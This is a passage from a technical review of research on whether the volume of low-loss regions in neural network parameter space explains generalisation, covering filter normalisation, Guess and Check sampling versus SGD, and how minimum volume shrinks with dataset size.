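In the MNIST network that Fan and colleagues used most, the first layer has 200,704 weights and the second has 32,768. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by more than 10^50,000 without changing the network's behaviour. This is far larger than the gap of 10^10,000 on SVHN. Dinh and colleagues also used the rule to prove that the connected low-loss region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume. Repeated rescaling produces ever larger copies of a small low-loss region if n_1 and n_2 differ, or infinitely many non-overlapping copies of equal size, all joined in one connected region, if they are equal.

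Fan and colleagues found a case in which the estimated volume does not change when the parameters are rescaled. Their model has two parameters and computes w_2 w_1 x, so only the product of the parameters matters. If the best product is 1 and the loss is acceptable when the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the acceptable region is an infinitely long strip between two curves. The part that straight lines from the minimum can reach without leaving the strip has an area of 0.68, whether the minimum is at (1, 1), (3, 1/3) or any other rescaled position.

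They leave open whether this holds more generally, but the rule above gives the answer for rescaling between two layers. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight and leaves the loss unchanged, so the region that straight lines reach from the rescaled minimum is the rescaled version of the original region. Its volume stays the same if n_1 = n_2, as in the two-parameter model, and changes otherwise.

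The standard remedy is filter normalisation, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit of a network. One draws a random direction d and rescales the part of it that belongs to each filter:

d_ij → (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) ‖θ_ij‖

Here θ_ij stands for the weights of filter j in layer i, and the double bars mean length. Each step is then proportional to the size of the weights it changes. If rescaling makes a layer's weights ten times as large, its steps also become ten times as large, so the rescaling does not change the measured volume.

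Li and colleagues show how plots of minima can mislead without filter normalisation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with batches of 128 images and again with batches of 8,192. In a plot without normalisation, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum narrow. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, the small-batch minimum looked narrow and the large-batch minimum wide, although the small-batch network still did better on test images. Small batches mean more updates, so weight decay had left the small-batch network with smaller weights, and a step of fixed length disturbs smaller weights more. With filter normalisation, the differences in sharpness were subtler and were consistent with test error.

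Fan and colleagues multiply each random number by the length of the filter it belongs to. Multiplying by the individual weight would not work, because a weight of zero would never move and a direction made up of such weights would seem infinitely long. When they left out this filter normalisation on MNIST, the results for different dataset sizes kept the same pattern but varied more between runs. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports networks whose loss still explodes along normalised directions, because controlling the size of the weight changes does not control the layers' outputs. Huang and colleagues, who also used filter normalisation, end by asking how volume should be defined in a space with these symmetries.

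### Volume as a probability

Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite volumes by measuring the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in the region around the trained network. For a Gaussian distribution, they replace r^N in each direction with the integral of the distribution's density times distance^(N−1), taken from the trained network out to the region's edge. A direction in which the parameters can change without limit then contributes a finite amount, because the density falls towards zero. The result depends on where the network lies, since a region far from typical starting weights has a low probability even if it is wide.

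The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the altered network's outputs differ from those of the trained network. It is zero when the two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ. The region usually ends where the average divergence reaches 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Calculating the divergence requires inputs but no labels.

To reduce the underestimate, Scherlis and Belrose sample long directions more often and correct for having done so, a technique known as importance sampling. They draw a random unit vector u, multiply it by a matrix P called a preconditioner, and measure the radius r along the resulting vector v = Pu. For ordinary volume, the estimate becomes

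V = B_N E[r^N / |v|^N]

where |v| is the length of v, and P must have determinant 1 so that it does not change volumes itself. In the ellipsoid with radii of 1 and 10, the ideal P stretches vectors ten times as much along the long axes as along the short ones. Then r/|v| equals the geometric mean, 3.16, for every direction, and a single sample gives the exact volume.

Real regions are not perfect ellipsoids, and nobody knows their axes in advance. On a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, using the inverse square root of the full Hessian gave hardly any improvement, although it should be a good guide to the axes because low curvature means a long axis. Using only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, and so did using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores for each parameter. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising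 and have no firm explanation. They used the Adam version for larger networks because it needs almost no extra computation.

When two preconditioners give different volume estimates, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate, because the probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. For larger networks, the Adam preconditioner raised the estimate to several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected samples, which more sampling alone would have been very unlikely to achieve. The corrected estimate is still a lower bound in practice, and Scherlis and Belrose say that its distance from the true volume is unknown.

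### Volume as description length

A probability can also be converted to a length in bits. Specifying a region that holds half of the probability takes one bit, and specifying one that holds a millionth takes about 20. The negative logarithm of the local volume is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to describe the network to someone who knows the starting distribution. By the minimum description length principle, a model should generalise well if it takes few bits in total to describe the model and then describe the data using the model. If two networks fit the data equally well, the one with the larger local volume has the shorter total description.

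For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a number. Part of the excess may come from underestimating the volume, and part from weights that have moved far from their typical starting values.

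From this reading, they predicted that networks that generalise poorly should have smaller local volumes than equally well-fitted networks that generalise well, and that local volume should mostly shrink during training as a network learns more. They tested the first prediction with the poisoning method on a ConvNeXt network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The fully trained poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned one, with or without the preconditioner. The difference also appeared when they measured KL divergence only on clean training images, on which the two networks behave alike. Someone who has never seen the poison data can therefore use local volume to detect the poisoning.

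For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time when its losses on validation data and poison data diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning, which kept the network simple for longer, and that memorising false labels made it complex later. A large local volume is therefore a sign of good generalisation only among networks that fit the training data about equally well, since an untrained network can also have a large volume.

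The second prediction held for both models. In checkpoints of Pythia, local volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. These checkpoints come from one training run, so the decline reflects learning over time and does not isolate the effect of a larger dataset.

### Beyond a single radius

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure the low-loss volume separately at each distance from a trained network. At a given distance, only a few directions may keep the loss low, and uniform sampling can miss most of them. They therefore use sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of candidate parameter settings towards low loss in stages. Each setting counts towards the volume with a weight that falls exponentially as its loss rises, so the volume has no sharp edge.

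In one experiment they trained networks with 2,461 parameters to tell odd digits from even ones in 512 shrunken MNIST images, and flipped each label with a probability between 0 and 50%. They kept only networks that fitted every label. The more labels they had flipped, the more strongly the low-loss volume contracted with distance from the trained network. The contraction was concentrated fairly close to the network, and farther out it was slow and similar at all noise levels, so a single radius or curvature cannot describe it.

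The result supports the link between false labels and small volumes with a better sampling method. Unlike the poisoning experiments, though, it compares networks in different loss landscapes, because flipping labels in the training set itself changes the landscape. In the poisoning experiments, the poisoned and normal networks are alternative solutions in the same landscape.

### How much a deliberately bad minimum can prove

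The poisoning experiments show that minima that generalise very badly exist close to the path of ordinary training, and that those measured have much smaller volumes than the minima that training finds. If the chance of reaching a minimum grows with its volume, that would explain why ordinary training doesn't end up in the bad ones. The results could have contradicted the volume hypothesis, because the method does not force poisoned minima to be small.

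The test is easy, however, because the two networks on SVHN differ by almost 70 percentage points in test accuracy. Practical questions about generalisation usually concern much smaller differences. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* reports that its curvature measure could hardly separate minima with similar test accuracy.

Besides lowering test accuracy, poisoning makes the minimum sharp. The poison examples come from the same source as the training examples, so many of them lie close to a training example that the network must classify differently, and the class boundary has to fit between the two. If a network fails on new data for another reason, such as having too few training examples, its boundaries may be smooth and far from every training point but in the wrong place. A fairer control adds extra examples with correct labels. Fan and colleagues found that in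 image classification this also yields smaller minima than ordinary training, though the same amount of poison shrinks them more. Small volume is therefore not specific to networks that generalise badly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise finds, in synthetic tasks, both flat and sharp networks that generalise perfectly.

Training might also prefer some regions for reasons other than their size. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences. For two low-loss regions A and B,

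P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

where P is the chance that training ends in a region, volume means probability under the starting distribution, and density measures how much training favours the region beyond its volume. Local volumes bear only on the first factor. There is some indirect evidence about the second. Huang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 architecture with 13 different optimisers, and all of the resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model. If the preferences of a particular optimiser were decisive, one would expect at least some of the 13 to do badly.

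The largest gap in the argument is that a poisoned minimum is only one bad minimum, and the total volume of bad minima depends on how many there are. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring a total volume in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They defined a function as the complete list of labels that a network gives to the training and test images, and its volume as the probability that random starting weights produce exactly that list, wherever in parameter space they lie. Rescaling the layers cannot change a function's volume, because it does not change the labels. They estimated these volumes with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

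They trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using attack sets of different sizes to produce a wide range of test accuracies. The logarithm of a function's volume correlated closely with test error. Sharpness correlated with it much more weakly, and the correlation broke down with some optimisers, including Adam. Separately, they rescaled a trained network by a factor of 5.9. Its sharpness jumped and soon fell back with further training, while the volume of its function did not change at first.

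Even so, each of these volumes belongs to a single function. The MNIST experiment had 1,000 test images in two classes. There is one way to label them all correctly and more than 10^299 ways to label exactly half correctly. For the perfect function to have more volume than all those poor ones combined, their volumes would have to be, on average, more than 10^299 times smaller. Attack sets yield only a handful of the poor functions, and probably not typical ones, since training tends to find functions with large volumes. Guess and Check's success rate on test data already reflects both the size and the number of the bad regions, so it doesn't need a sample of bad networks.

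## Fitting a network by random guessing

Guess and Check samples networks that fit the training data in proportion to their volume under the prior, whether that volume lies in one large basin or many small ones. It is therefore the most direct test of the volume hypothesis.

A network fits if it makes no training errors. If it takes M draws to collect N fitting networks, N/M estimates the fraction of parameter space that fits the training set. The average test accuracy of the N networks estimates the accuracy of a typical fitting network, which depends on the volume shares. These are total volumes under a stated prior, so the method needs no choice of radius or directions and avoids the faults of the local-volume estimator. The scale of the weights hardly matters, because in a network with rectifier units and no biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number leaves every predicted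 class unchanged.

### Guessing against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognising digits, with more than 10,000 parameters. They took two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and trained on 2 to 32 images. A network this large can fit that few images and still misclassify all 10,000 test examples. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Wider networks did better than narrow ones.

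This similarity holds only when the networks being compared have a similar normalised loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights pushes the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the raw loss is not a useful way to compare networks that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of each layer before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by the result, and compared guessing with SGD inside each bin. They state in their slides that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have a higher normalised loss than those SGD finds.

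Whether it is fair to compare networks within loss bins depends on the claim being tested. SGD is designed to lower the loss, so comparing networks at equal loss isolates any further bias it has towards networks that generalise well. But if most networks that fit the training data fall in the high-loss bins and SGD ends up in the low-loss ones, then SGD finds atypical networks. Volume might still explain why those networks generalise, but not how training finds them.

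Chiang and colleagues also tried two search methods that can handle more images and classes. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best setting so far. Both reached test accuracies similar to SGD's. According to the slides, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that improves step by step follows its own path through parameter space and need not sample regions in proportion to their volume. The results do show that a network trained without gradients can generalise.

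### A poor start for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. In their main experiment, they collected 2,000 LeNets per method that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and tested them on 2,008 images. They tried four priors: uniform between −1 and 1, uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, and the uniform and Gaussian versions of Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that scales the starting weights according to each layer's size.

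| How the networks were obtained | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |
| SGD, started from guessed networks that already fit | 95% |

Guessing gave similar accuracies under all four priors, while SGD's accuracy depended heavily on the starting weights. Large weights produce large outputs. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. At m = 20 its slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the gradient is almost zero as soon as SGD has classified every training image correctly. SGD then stops with a class boundary that may run close to the training images. Peleg and Hein conclude that Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guessing with SGD that stopped too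 early.

For the last row of the table, Peleg and Hein used 500 guessed networks, with an average test accuracy of 82.5%, as starting points for SGD. These networks already fitted every training image, yet nearly all of them improved on the test images. The final networks also looked much like those that SGD reaches from ordinary random weights. SGD therefore moves within the fitting region from typical networks towards better, less typical ones. Peleg and Hein infer that networks as good as SGD's occupy only a small volume of the fitting region.

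Guessing still does far better than chance. If every labelling of the test images were equally likely, the average test error would be 50%. Guessed networks have an error of about 17%, an improvement one can credit to the architecture and the prior. Properly initialised SGD cuts the error further, to under 4%.

### Networks at equal loss

The volume hypothesis could still hold if SGD's networks are better only because their loss is lower, and randomly drawn networks with the same normalised loss would be just as good. Testing this requires comparing networks within bins of similar loss, but with proper starting weights, Peleg and Hein found that the two groups' losses overlapped too little for this to be practical. They created some overlap by examining SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses resembled those of guessed networks. SGD was still more accurate, both on average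 and within bins. This counts against the explanation at fairly high losses, but guessing finds too few networks to settle the matter at the low losses that fully trained networks reach.

The result of a comparison in bins also depends on how one normalises the loss. Let g(x) be the difference between a network's two outputs for an image x, so that the class boundary lies where g is zero, and let L be the steepest slope of g with respect to the image. For any point z on the boundary,

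|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L ‖x − z‖

so the image lies at least |g(x)|/L from the boundary. Dividing g by L removes the arbitrary scale of the weights and leaves a quantity with a geometric meaning. Computing L exactly is hard, so Peleg and Hein use the steepest slope at any training or test image.

Chiang and colleagues instead divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The product is an upper bound on L, but it can be far larger than L, and the gap tends to grow with width. For example, a layer that passes on 100 values unchanged contributes a factor of 1 to the slope, but its Frobenius norm is 10. With 400 values, the norm is 20. The same normalised loss therefore means different things in narrow and wide networks.

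The effect of width on test accuracy depends on how the loss is normalised. Among guessed networks in the same bin of Frobenius-normalised loss, wider ones have higher test accuracy, as Chiang and colleagues reported, but they have lower accuracy when the bins use slope-normalised loss. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all guessed networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

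### Wider and deeper networks

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD, Peleg and Hein varied the size of the network and checked whether guessing and SGD responded the same way. An effect seen with both methods must come from the architecture, while one seen only with SGD must come from the optimiser. They used LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks. For each training set size, they generated 100 networks that fit the training data with each method, and they repeated this with four sets of images.

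Width mainly affected SGD. On MNIST, SGD's test accuracy rose as the LeNets widened from 269 to 43,746 parameters. The accuracy of guessed networks stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The fraction of draws that fitted the training images also changed little. Widening the network therefore had little effect on the share of parameter space that fits the data or on the typical test accuracy within it. The margins of SGD's networks grew with width, while those of guessed networks grew only slightly.

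This is awkward for the volume hypothesis, because Chiang and colleagues had offered it partly to explain why larger networks do better even though they can overfit in more ways. Peleg and Hein also trained the narrowest network on 400 images, and it fitted all of them and generalised well. So even that network has good parameter settings, but SGD does not reach them with only a few images.

To test the effect of depth, Peleg and Hein started from a LeNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers and repeatedly removed the largest layer until two remained. On MNIST, this reduced the network from 4,753 parameters to 198. Deeper guessed networks did consistently worse, and fewer draws fitted the training images. With SGD, accuracy either fell as depth increased or stayed level. SGD's bias could make up for LeNet's extra depth on easy pairs of digits, such as 0 and 7, but on harder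 pairs, such as 3 and 5, its accuracy fell, as it did with guessing. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. They do not claim that depth harms networks in general, and they suspect that deeper guessed networks would also do well with enough data.

### What Peleg and Hein's result means for the hypothesis

Later work cites this study both for and against the volume hypothesis. Fan and colleagues say the hypothesis implies that guessed networks generalise similarly to those found by gradient descent, and that Chiang and colleagues and Peleg and Hein both verified this on small versions of MNIST. Pakman and colleagues cite Peleg and Hein as evidence against the hypothesis, because the guessed networks did worse than those trained with SGD.

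Pakman and colleagues describe the finding correctly. The study gives the nearly equal figures of 82.8% and 83.6% as an example of what goes wrong when SGD starts from badly scaled weights. With standard starting weights, the gap is more than 13 percentage points, so volume alone does not account for SGD's performance in these experiments.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that architecture and prior give more volume to networks that generalise to some degree than to networks that perform at chance or worse. Guessing and SGD also respond similarly to depth, which suggests that the architecture affects which networks SGD finds. Neither result shows how large the gap would be with thousands of training images. It could close in theory, because *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that networks drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data generalise, given enough examples,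 when a much smaller network can explain the data.

### The cost of guessing

The experiments are small because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training images. A random labelling of n images in two classes is entirely correct with probability 2^(−n), so one success takes 2^n attempts on average. That is 65,536 attempts for 16 images and about 4.3 billion for 32. Ten classes would take 10^n attempts, or 10^30 for 30 images.

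Random guessing takes fewer draws if neural networks favour the true labels. The average test accuracy of guessed networks shows how many fewer, because it equals the expected fraction of the fitting volume that also classifies the next example correctly. If this fraction stays at 82.8% from the 16th image of a 0 or 7 to the 32nd, the extra 16 images divide the volume by about 20, whereas random labels would divide it by 65,536. Even if the first 16 images were as hard to fit as randomly labelled ones, finding a network that fits all 32 would take roughly 1.3 million draws instead of 4.3 billion.

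Peleg and Hein plot the measured success rates against the 2^(−n) baseline but don't give the numbers. A supplementary experiment still implies a rough lower limit, because they ran guessing with 128 training images of the digits 0 and 7. (Pakman and colleagues describe the study as going up to only 32.) Guessing 128 labels correctly at random would take about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts, more than any computer could make. Even if finding each network that fitted all 128 images took a trillion draws, the networks that fitted the images so far must have classified the next one correctly about 80% of the time, as a geometric average over the 128 steps. The architecture therefore strongly favours the true labels, at least for this easy pair of digits.

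Random networks are not always more likely than random labels to match the training set. Many give almost every image the same class, and these fail once the training set contains both classes. Peleg and Hein note that with very few images this can push the success rate below 2^(−n), the chance that random labels match all n images.

Pakman and colleagues also point out that guessing takes at most 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a single draw produces the target function. This limit holds for any number of training examples, because the target function fits all of them. For real image tasks nobody knows p, and 1/p may be far too many draws to be practical. Pakman and colleagues call guessing infeasible for larger training sets or more than two classes, and they used a different sampler to reach 600 images.

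### SGD as a sampler of functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) approximated the outcome of random guessing mathematically instead of running it. They used 10,000 training images from MNIST, with even digits as one class and odd digits as the other, and compared how often SGD and random sampling would each arrive at a given function. A function is again a complete list of labels. All the functions fit the training images and differ only in their labels for 100 test images, so there are 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30.

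They used SGD to train a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a million times from different starting weights. They stopped each run when the training accuracy reached 100% and counted how often each function appeared. This frequency measures the size of the function's basin of attraction. For random sampling, they estimated each function's share of the total fitting volume, which they compared with its frequency under SGD.

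The two distributions were very similar. SGD and random sampling had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the random samples. In both cases, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the probabilities of these functions under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

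The low error of random sampling means that the functions that generalise well have large enough volumes to outweigh the huge number of bad functions. Fewer than one in 10^24 of the possible labellings of 100 images have three errors or fewer. For these to dominate the total volume, each must on average have at least 10^24 times the volume of the others. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement between random sampling and several other optimisers, including Adam, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, though the match was looser in some cases. On a dataset of radar measurements with 301 training examples, Adam had an average error of 4.59% and random sampling 5.41%.

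Mingard and colleagues approximated these volumes by replacing the random networks with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that one can condition on data with standard formulas. It matches randomly drawn networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein object that the result therefore does not apply to practical networks. They also found that width hardly affects guessing, which weakens their objection somewhat, but the fully connected layers of their widest LeNet had at most 120 units, and they tested it on few images.

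The choice of loss is a separate problem. In their main comparison, Mingard and colleagues treated classification as regression, using squared error with targets of +1 and −1. Their randomly sampled networks therefore had to output values near these targets on the training images, whereas Guess and Check only requires outputs with the correct sign. The stricter condition excludes networks that classify the training images correctly but with some outputs close to zero, which may be common among Peleg and Hein's guesses.

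With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, Mingard and colleagues did use the condition of zero training errors. The formulas then have no exact solution, so they added a second approximation, expectation propagation, which replaces an intractable distribution with a simpler one. The probabilities still correlated strongly with those of the optimisers but matched them less closely, and they suspect the approximation caused this.

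We therefore can't attribute the contrast with Peleg and Hein to dataset size alone. With 16 images, properly initialised SGD made less than a quarter as many test errors as guessing, and with 10,000 it made slightly more than the Gaussian process. But the network width, the classification task and the condition for fitting the data also differed between the two experiments. Isolating the effect of dataset size would require changing only the number of training images.

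## Image classifiers trained on growing datasets

Random guessing is impractical for thousands of images, but researchers can measure the low-loss region around a single trained network at almost any dataset size. Fan and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. These local volumes describe individual minima, not the total share of parameter space that good networks occupy.

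They trained networks on nested sets of images from each collection, starting with a small random subset and ending with the whole collection, so a network trained on a larger set also learned the images in the smaller ones. The MNIST sets ranged from 60 images to 60,000, and the CIFAR-10 sets from 50 to 50,000. They placed the edge of each region where the mean training loss reached 0.1, and measured each region along 500 random, filter-normalised directions. They repeated the experiments with different starting weights and random subsets.

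The measurements allow three comparisons: many networks in one landscape, one network as its landscape changes, and a new network in each landscape.

### Many networks in one landscape

In the loss landscape of 60 MNIST images, the networks trained on 60, 600, 6,000 and 60,000 images all have a low loss, so the loss doesn't show which one was trained on the 60 images alone. The network trained on only 60 images has the largest volume and the lowest test accuracy, 67.5%. The network trained on 60,000 images reaches 97.7%, but its volume in this landscape is much smaller. The ordering is the same for CIFAR-10, where test accuracy is 19.7% after training on 50 images and 52.8% after training on 50,000.

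This ranking does not depend on raising small differences in radius to a very high power. In both collections, random steps away from the small-data networks went further before reaching the threshold than any steps away from the networks trained on everything. The shortest, average and longest distances all give the same ranking. A few very long axes that random directions miss could in principle still reverse the order of the true volumes.

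The result supports the volume hypothesis in one respect, since training on 60 images finds the larger minimum and never the smaller, better ones. It contradicts the flat minima hypothesis, because the sharper minima do better on test images. Poisoned minima are also small but do worse, so small minima in a small-data landscape can generalise either very well or very badly. Fan and colleagues suggest that the landscape contains many sharp minima that generalise badly and a few that generalise well, so an algorithm that looked for sharp minima would usually find a bad one.

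The comparison covers only networks obtained by training on more images, so it cannot show how many other minima exist, or whether the good ones together occupy more volume than the poor ones. There is an indirect argument that they do not. If training lands in regions roughly in proportion to their volume, and networks with 97% accuracy held most of the volume that fits the 60 images, then training on those images should usually give 97% accuracy. It gives 67.5%, so under the first assumption these networks must hold only a small share of that volume.

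### One network as images are added

The volume of the low-loss region around a fixed network almost always shrinks as the dataset grows. It shrinks abruptly once the dataset includes images the network wasn't trained on. The network's mean loss then rises quickly and often passes 0.1, at which point the region disappears.

This has to happen to the network trained on 60 images, because it misclassifies about 32.5% of new images and each error adds at least 0.69 to the summed loss. Its expected loss per new image is therefore at least 0.22. Even if its loss on the original 60 were zero, adding about 50 typical new images would raise the mean loss above 0.1.

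Low-loss regions show no clear pattern in how fast they shrink before they disappear. Networks trained on large datasets sometimes lose volume faster than the others at first. The order of the volumes mostly stays the same from one landscape to the next, except that some networks no longer have a low-loss region. In the 600-image landscape, for example, the network trained on 60 images has lost its region, and the network trained on 600 has the largest of those that remain. More data therefore changes which minimum is largest mainly by eliminating the ones that were larger, and the new largest minimum generalises better.

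In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same 1,000 MNIST images from different starting weights, then added images from outside the training set to the data used to compute the loss. They used much higher loss thresholds so that the networks would keep some volume on the new images. All the volumes declined, but networks with higher test accuracy generally kept slightly larger volumes, and the difference became clearer as the dataset grew. This is expected under mean loss, where a fixed network's volume on a large dataset depends on its loss on new data.

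### A new network at each dataset size

The remaining comparison uses the volume of each network's minimum, measured on the data that the network was trained on. In all four image collections, this volume falls as the dataset grows. At each dataset size, however, the minimum found by training is still the largest of those sampled, larger than the minima from bigger datasets measured in the same loss landscape.

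The decline follows a simple curve across a thousandfold range of dataset sizes. Because the longest radius dominates the estimate, log V is approximately N log r_max plus a constant, where N is the number of parameters and r_max is the longest of the sampled radii. Plotting log V against the logarithm of the dataset size D gives roughly a straight line. Dividing its slope by N gives the exponent α in

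r_max ∝ D^α

For the main MNIST network, α is −0.1835. Going from 60 to 60,000 images multiplies the radius by 1,000^(−0.1835), or about 0.28. This network has 235,146 parameters, so if the region shrinks by this factor in every direction, its volume falls by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 1.7 million parameters and a more negative α, so the same calculation gives a fall of about 1.7 million orders of magnitude. These totals are much less certain than the radii, because measurements along random directions mostly reflect the steep axes of a region, and the flat axes may have shrunk by a different amount.

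The table gives the exponents for different tasks, architectures and training methods. The column of radii follows from α.

| Dataset and network | α | Radius after a thousandfold increase in data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, one more layer | −0.1804 | 0.29 | 66.7% | 97.6% |
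| MNIST, trained with SGD | −0.1447 | 0.37 | 68.1% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 0.55 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.3747 | 0.08 | 63.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 0.10 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 0.20 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

The convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, have higher accuracy and a slower decline in radius. Fan and colleagues see a general trend in which methods that do better with a given amount of data have exponents closer to zero. They propose that this happens because a method with low test loss produces a landscape that already resembles the one for unlimited data, so adding images changes it less.

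The trend holds within each collection but not between collections. The Fashion-MNIST networks are far more accurate than the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, yet the radius of their low-loss regions shrinks slightly faster. The fits for the convolutional networks use fewer runs and omit the landscape of the full dataset, which took too much computation to measure. For SVHN, only two networks trained on 60,000 images reached a low enough training loss, so the volumes at that size are small and erratic.

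### How much the exponent depends on the measurement

For the same networks, α depends considerably on the loss threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the MNIST exponent from −0.1835 to −0.2647, and the radius over the whole range falls to 0.16 of its initial value instead of 0.28. In a quadratic bowl with zero loss at the bottom, a lower threshold would shorten every radius by the same factor and leave α unchanged, so the real regions must differ from such bowls.

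A small leftover training loss is one possible reason for the difference between the two exponents. Suppose the network trained on 60,000 images has a mean loss of 0.007 at its minimum, while the one trained on 60 has almost none. The leftover loss would shorten the first network's radius by less than 4% at a threshold of 0.1, but by 45% at a threshold of 0.01, which would account for the whole difference.

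Filter normalisation matters even more. Without it, α for the same MNIST networks is −0.0863, which is less than half as steep and almost identical to the figure for the convolutional networks with filter normalisation. Removing filter normalisation therefore changes α about as much as switching to the convolutional architecture. Filter normalisation expresses each radius relative to the size of the weights, so the exponents may differ because the weights grow with the dataset. Growth by a factor of about two over the full range of dataset sizes would explain the difference.

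Other changes make less difference. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the dataset) gives an exponent of −0.2116, so the decline is not simply a result of stopping too early. Measuring along only 50 directions gives −0.1892. For CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold to 0.01 changes the exponent from −0.3394 to −0.3858. The trend has the same direction in every variant, but the value of α depends on both the network and the way it is measured, so it would be risky to treat α as a fixed constant or to compare values from experiments with different thresholds.

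One also cannot use the power law to find a better minimum with little data, because it relates minima in different landscapes and does not identify which small minimum in the 60-image landscape generalises.

### When a volume grows

Fan and colleagues used unbalanced classes to find a case in which more data enlarges a region. They trained a network on a subset of MNIST in which some digits were much more common than others. They then measured the region's volume on a smaller, evenly balanced subset, and added images back until they had restored the original imbalance. The volume rose as the dataset grew. The same happened with CIFAR-10.

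This happens because the loss is averaged over all images. Suppose a change to the weights produces a mean loss of 0.02 on the common classes and 0.30 on the rare ones. If the dataset has equal numbers of common and rare images, the overall mean is 0.16 and the altered network lies outside the region. If common classes make up 90% of the images, the mean drops to 0.048 and the same network lies inside, even though it classifies the rare images just as badly.

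The region grows in this example because the network has already trained on all the images involved and does well on the common ones. New images from an unchanged distribution usually have a higher loss than the training images, so adding them usually shrinks the region. Growth in this experiment therefore reflects a change in the mix of images and isn't evidence that the network has improved.

### Fixed datasets, where flatter is often better

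Many studies have linked flat minima with good generalisation, and Fan and colleagues reproduce some of that evidence. They trained networks on a fixed number of MNIST images with different batch sizes. Small batches led to minima with larger volumes and higher test accuracy. Training steps are noisier with small batches, which tends to push a network out of narrow regions.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat minima. At each step it reduces the highest loss found in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Its minima had larger volumes than AdamW's and slightly higher test accuracy: 67.8% compared with 67.5% when trained on 60 MNIST images, and 97.8% compared with 97.7% when trained on 60,000. The volumes of the SAM minima still fell as the dataset grew, with an exponent of −0.1485.

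These findings are compatible with large datasets producing sharp minima. Among networks trained on the same dataset, the flatter ones may do slightly better because their class boundaries stay further from the training images. Extra images give the network new information, and fitting them may force the boundary through narrower gaps. On MNIST, the extra images improve accuracy by 30 percentage points, while SAM improves it by less than one point.

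Even networks trained on the same MNIST images, from 50 different starting points, show only a noisy relation between volume and test accuracy. Plain SGD generally found smaller minima than AdamW, but its accuracy was slightly higher.

Larger models provide stronger evidence against a general rule. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared the sharpness of models trained on the same data, measuring it on the same training points. They scaled each weight change by the size of that weight, so rescaling the layers could not affect the result. Their main measure was the largest rise in loss within a small range of weight changes. They also tested average measures, which are closer to volume, and found no consistent relation with test error.

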